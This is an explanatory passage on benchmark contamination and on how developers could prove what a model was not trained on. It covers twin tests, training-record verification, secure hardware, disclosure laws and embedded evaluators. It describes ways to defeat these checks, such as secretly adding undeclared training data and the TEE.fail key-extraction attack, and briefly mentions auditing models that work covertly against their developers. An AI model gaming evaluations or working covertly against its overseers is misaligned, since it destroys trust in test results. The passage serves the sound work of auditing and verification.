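An AUC of 0.70 is also far from proof. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that a detector should be judged by the share of seen items it catches while wrongly flagging at most 1 in 1,000 unseen items. At that limit, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 would catch only about 9 in 1,000 seen items, assuming the scores for seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width. Combining many questions helps, but a yearly mathematics contest such as AIME has only 30. By Shihab and colleagues' formula, the model would need to have seen about 60% of them before a tester could expect to notice.

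### Writing the test again

A tester can also write new questions like those in the original test and see whether the model's score drops. In 2023, an informal version of this method cast doubt on OpenAI's report that it had found no contamination in GPT-4's results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 but none in a more recent set. The newer problems may have been harder, though, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

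For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to closely resemble those in GSM8K. Problems in the two sets took similar numbers of steps to solve and had answers of similar size. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder. When other people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

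Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization explains part of the drops.

A twin test works on any closed model, because the tester needs only the model's answers. It also measures how much the old score overstates the model's ability at this kind of problem. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. But for a model with about 80% accuracy, a drop of up to 3 points on tests of this length could easily be luck.

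A model whose score doesn't drop on the twin test may still have trained on the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems generally, even if they have seen GSM8K. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of only its largest model. Twin tests can also leak, like any semi-private test set, so the team kept a few problems in reserve.

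### The blind spot

No contamination test can detect training on lookalike tasks, because that training doesn't use any test items. A twin test can't detect it either, because training on a million similar problems prepares a model equally well for both tests. At best, a tester finds hints. For example, Gemini 3 had learned ARC-AGI's colour code, but it was unclear how.

Contamination, like practice, can raise a model's scores on questions it hasn't seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded duplicates of some benchmark questions also raised scores on the benchmark's other questions. In that case, comparing scores on seen and unseen questions from the same test would underestimate how much the training had helped.

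Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 developers train their models for a test, 100 of them on actual test items and 400 only on lookalikes. An audit detects 60% of the models trained on actual items and wrongly flags 5% of the others as contaminated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on test items | 60 | 40 |
| Trained on lookalikes only | 20 | 380 |
| Did not target the test | 25 | 475 |

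Only 57% of the 105 flagged models are contaminated, so a statistical flag by itself justifies an investigation but doesn't prove contamination. Verbatim recitation of an unpublished answer would be far stronger evidence, because an uncontaminated model would be very unlikely to produce one by chance. Even that would only support the claim that the model was exposed to the answer, and the developer might not have known.

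A clean result is even weaker evidence of whether a developer targeted the test. Among the 895 models that the audit doesn't flag, 47% come from developers who targeted the test, compared with 50% before the audit. An audit that caught every contaminated model and never raised a false alarm would lower that figure only to 44%.

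## Can a developer prove what a model was not trained on?

A clean audit is only weak evidence that a developer didn't target a test, so a developer that didn't target it has to supply better evidence itself. Proving that a model wasn't trained on certain material is much harder than proving that it was. One recited answer can show that a model trained on a text, but ruling out training on any similar material takes a complete training record and a reason to trust it. The record also has to be for the model that took the test, not a related model with cleaner training data. Prize organisers get all this by retraining small systems themselves, but retraining a frontier model is too expensive.

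### Proving the computation

In theory the best evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a certain dataset, and nothing else, produced a certain set of weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a scheme that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a trillion-parameter model would take up to 28 hours, and training takes many thousands of updates. *OVIG* (2026) also describes such proofs as requiring too much computation for routine training of large models.

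Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper alternative that they call proof of training data. It works in five steps:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item of data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code completely. The combined hashes produce a seed, which fixes the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
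2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly came just before it.
5. The verifier re-runs a few segments of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints.

A developer that trained on a test can't hide this later by deleting the test questions from its dataset. Deleting them would change the seed, and with it the order of all the remaining data, so the checkpoints would no longer match. Step 4 works because a language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern, and the verifier can look for it with only 1% of the data.

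Step 5 needs some tolerance, because small differences in hardware prevent any two runs from ending with identical weights. If S is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, E the reported one at the end, and R the result of the re-run, the verifier calculates

error = |R − E| / ½(|R − S| + |E − S|)

where the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the re-run ends 0.1 units from the reported result, the error is about 1%. The verifier compares this with the usual error between honest runs.

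Without the re-running, the tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For GPT-4, using Epoch AI's estimate of its training computation, that would require roughly 250 Nvidia H100 chips running for a month. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $360,000. A large prize could cover that, but two people with a $1,000 bet could not.

### What the record can miss

Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own scheme with GPT-2, a small language model. When they joined the records of two separate training runs, the weights jumped at the join and memory of the earlier data disappeared. Filling the gap with made-up checkpoints hid the jump but failed the memory test.

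Secretly adding data was a more successful attack. The memory test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which extra texts to look for. The verifier has to notice an unusual change in the weights or happen to re-run the right segment. Suppose that the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 10 of them at random:

| Segments with undeclared data | Chance of re-running at least one |
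|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 500 | 99.9% |

Even re-running the right segment may not reveal a small addition. A benchmark with a million tokens of questions would make up one part in 15 million of a dataset as large as Llama 3's. The scheme therefore works best against practice material spread through much of the training and worst against contamination. Statistical detection from outside has the opposite strengths.

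However, developers add much of that practice during reinforcement learning. The scheme doesn't apply there because it needs all the data in advance, and the model generates its attempts during training. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study of how states could check one another's AI work, suggests re-running segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

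The developer could also do the re-running on its own machines and save more frequent checkpoints, until the verifier has only a short stretch to check. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar search to find the step at which two trainers' results diverge. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the trainers re-run less than 1.1% of the program but have to store a few terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) saves space by keeping only the segments that a random draw selects for checking and deleting the others after each pass through the data. That would help less with a large language model, which may go through most of its data only once.

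### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma record training as it happens. At each update, their software stores hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. The software also repeats randomly chosen updates to check them. A verifier can later ask whether a particular text was in the training data. Their certificate can show that the developer used undeclared data, but it doesn't reveal what the data were.

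For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. The same slowdown could add $19 million to a $100 million training run. Liu and Sharma also rely on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and assume that the developer can't tamper with it. This is a big assumption when the developer is a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and a strong interest in the result.

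The verifier needs at least the final weights to confirm that test questions were left out of training, so outsiders can't use the method to certify anything about a model they can reach only through an API. An auditor working inside the company could have the weights, but a forecaster could not. The check also looks only for exact pieces of text, so if a question had been reworded, the check would miss it.

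Even a perfect training record covers only the training run it describes. Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one. If the older model had practised on thousands of grid games, its written reasoning could pass some of that skill to the new model, even though the new model's record would contain no games. A strict clause would have to cover the older model's training too.

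Someone would still have to decide which items in the record count as lookalike tasks. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, has 15 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one document in a million would leave 15,000 for people to read, and nobody would know how many lookalikes it had missed. A limit on a defined kind of task, such as "no more than 1,000 games played on a coloured grid", is easier to check than a ban on "similar tasks".

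### Testing inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in an encrypted model, and the organiser an encrypted test. The chip signs a statement listing the hashes of everything loaded, and both parties check it before releasing their decryption keys. The test runs inside the sealed area and only the score comes out, so the organiser can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

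This would protect a semi-private test much better than a promise to delete it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using GPT-2 in place of a commercial model. But the protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. The organiser should therefore run the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

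A sealed test does not show what a model was trained on earlier, because the effects of any practice are already in the weights. However, the signed statement includes a hash that identifies the exact weights tested. If a trusted training record ends with the same hash, the organiser knows that the record belongs to that model.

### Published summaries

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers give the amount of data in broad ranges, name large public datasets, describe other sources, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from each. They also have to describe any use of customers' data or of text written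 by other AI models.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources and approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether they include copyrighted or licensed material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Neither summary could prove that a developer complied with a clause such as "not trained on this benchmark", because both leave out most individual items. Under the EU template, a public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a benchmark is far smaller than that. A list of domains that includes GitHub doesn't show whether the developer collected the benchmark's files from there. A summary could occasionally show that a developer had broken such a clause, for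 example if it lists a collection of old exams.

Many developers disclose little beyond what the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 items of information. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 41. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Training data was among the subjects companies were least open about. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the dataset. It also gave outside auditors access. Full disclosure is therefore possible for a commercial company, though most milestones are not about IBM's models.

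### Inspectors inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the non-profit METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block the researchers' reports, but it can remove information in a few categories, including the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

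METR had been working at Anthropic since August on a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but it doesn't list training data among the material reviewed. METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 when it counted only Anthropic's models, but 1.4 when it included other developers' models. One possible explanation for the gap was that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. METR couldn't settle that in eleven weeks inside one company, because the answer also depends on how the other developers train their models.

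Readers can't check much of this work either. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that include access to "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. These terms go further than the arrangement for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR worked partly from OpenAI's written answers and OpenAI had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

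| Assessor | Subject | Access to training material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Relevant training data, checkpoints and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model's attempts, and checkpoints |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Many transcripts from past training and test runs |
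| Goodfire | Monitoring training through the model's internal workings | The model's internals |

The access thus covers some training data, but none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI prepared its models for benchmarks. Transluce adds in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Those messages would be a good place to look for evidence that a team had ordered training tasks with a particular test in mind. OpenAI told NPR that the field had no standards for such assessments yet and that the company expected to deepen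 its relationships with the assessors.

METR's access comes closest to what a milestone needs, because lookalike games would appear among the attempts it can sample. An assessor who drew 3,000 attempts at random from the complete log and found no grid games could be 95% confident that such games made up less than 0.1% of the run. A run of 10 million attempts could still include almost 10,000 of them. Sampling can therefore rule out practice on a massive scale but can't show that there was none.

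Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors test a developer's specific safety claims. The same procedure would suit a claim about training, such as "grid games made up less than 0.1% of this run". A milestone's organiser could ask a developer to add such a claim to the list that an assessor tests.

### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers' main argument is that their choice of training data is a trade secret. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence in METR's report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. xAI made a similar trade-secret argument when it sued in December 2025 to block California's disclosure law.

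This is a strong argument against publishing a complete dataset, but a developer could still answer a narrow question. Competitors would learn very little from hearing that a model had not trained on grid games. If the answer is too sensitive to publish, an auditor can check it in private.

Developers also keep their training data secret because of lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a published list of sources would help other authors sue. But a developer could allow a search for exam questions without listing the books in its data. Courts can also order developers to open their data. In The New York Times's copyright case, the newspaper's lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided, so an opponent can evidently inspect training data confidentially.

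Anthropic also warns that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. For example, someone who knew exactly which websites a developer collects data from could plant harmful text there. This risk is a reason to limit who sees the sources, but it hardly applies to a yes-or-no answer about one benchmark. Honest developers have all these reasons for secrecy too, so a refusal to publish training data is only weak evidence that a developer targeted a test.

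### Signed statements, penalties and testimony

If no one can inspect the training, an organiser can ask the developer to sign a statement that it obeyed the ban on targeting. The statement's value as evidence depends on how many developers would sign falsely. In the invented example where half of all developers obey the ban, a pass alone raised the observer's estimate to 36%. If every developer who obeyed the ban signs, and so do half of those who broke it, a pass with a signature raises the estimate to 43%. If only one in ten of those who broke the ban would sign, the estimate rises to 58%.

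A penalty can discourage developers from signing false statements, but it has to be large if detection is unlikely. If a pass is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Losing a prize or a place on a leaderboard costs far less than that, although the damage to the company's reputation may cost more. People who run a bet lack the EU's power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving the Commission false information in response to a formal request.

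Employees may know what a model was trained on even if the company won't say. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, can interview some OpenAI employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. A milestone could include the same rule, so that a developer's refusal is at least recorded. The law protects employees who speak without permission only in some cases. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, but training on a benchmark would usually be neither.

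Meta's Llama 4 shows why the wording of a denial matters. In April 2025, after anonymous claims that Meta had trained the model on test sets, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied it. The following January, Yann LeCun, who had just left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can choose the best model for each benchmark without training on any of the test sets.

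A useful statement therefore has to report a search and its result instead of denying an intention:

> We searched for the test's items, and for tasks of the kind defined in the rules, in the data from every stage of this model's training, including tasks we bought and text written by other models. We found [number] test items and [number] tasks of that kind. We tested [number] versions of the model on this test or on copies of it. [Name] ran the search on [date], and [auditor] may repeat it.

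A false number is easier to expose than a false claim about motives, because a single document or former employee can contradict it. The statement also covers selection, which the denial about Llama 4 did not.

### Which clauses each proof could support

| Proof | A clause it could support | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full training record with random re-running | "None of these exact questions was in the pretraining data" | That no small addition escaped the checks |
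| The same record, searched by an auditor | "Fewer than 1,000 tasks of this defined kind" | The auditor's search, and the records of any models that wrote training data |
| Secure hardware | "The developer never saw the test, and these exact weights took it" | The chip and whoever has physical access to it |
| Published summary | "The developer disclosed its main sources" | Almost everything about individual items |
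| Embedded assessor | "Tasks of this kind made up less than 0.1% of this run" | That the log was complete and the sample random |
| Signed statement | Any clause about training | The signer |

A full training record could have made the old Metaculus limit on SAT exams workable, at least for exact copies, because an auditor could have counted them. But the developer would have had to start keeping the record before training. A milestone that relies on such proof therefore has to be announced early, because models trained without a record can't qualify.
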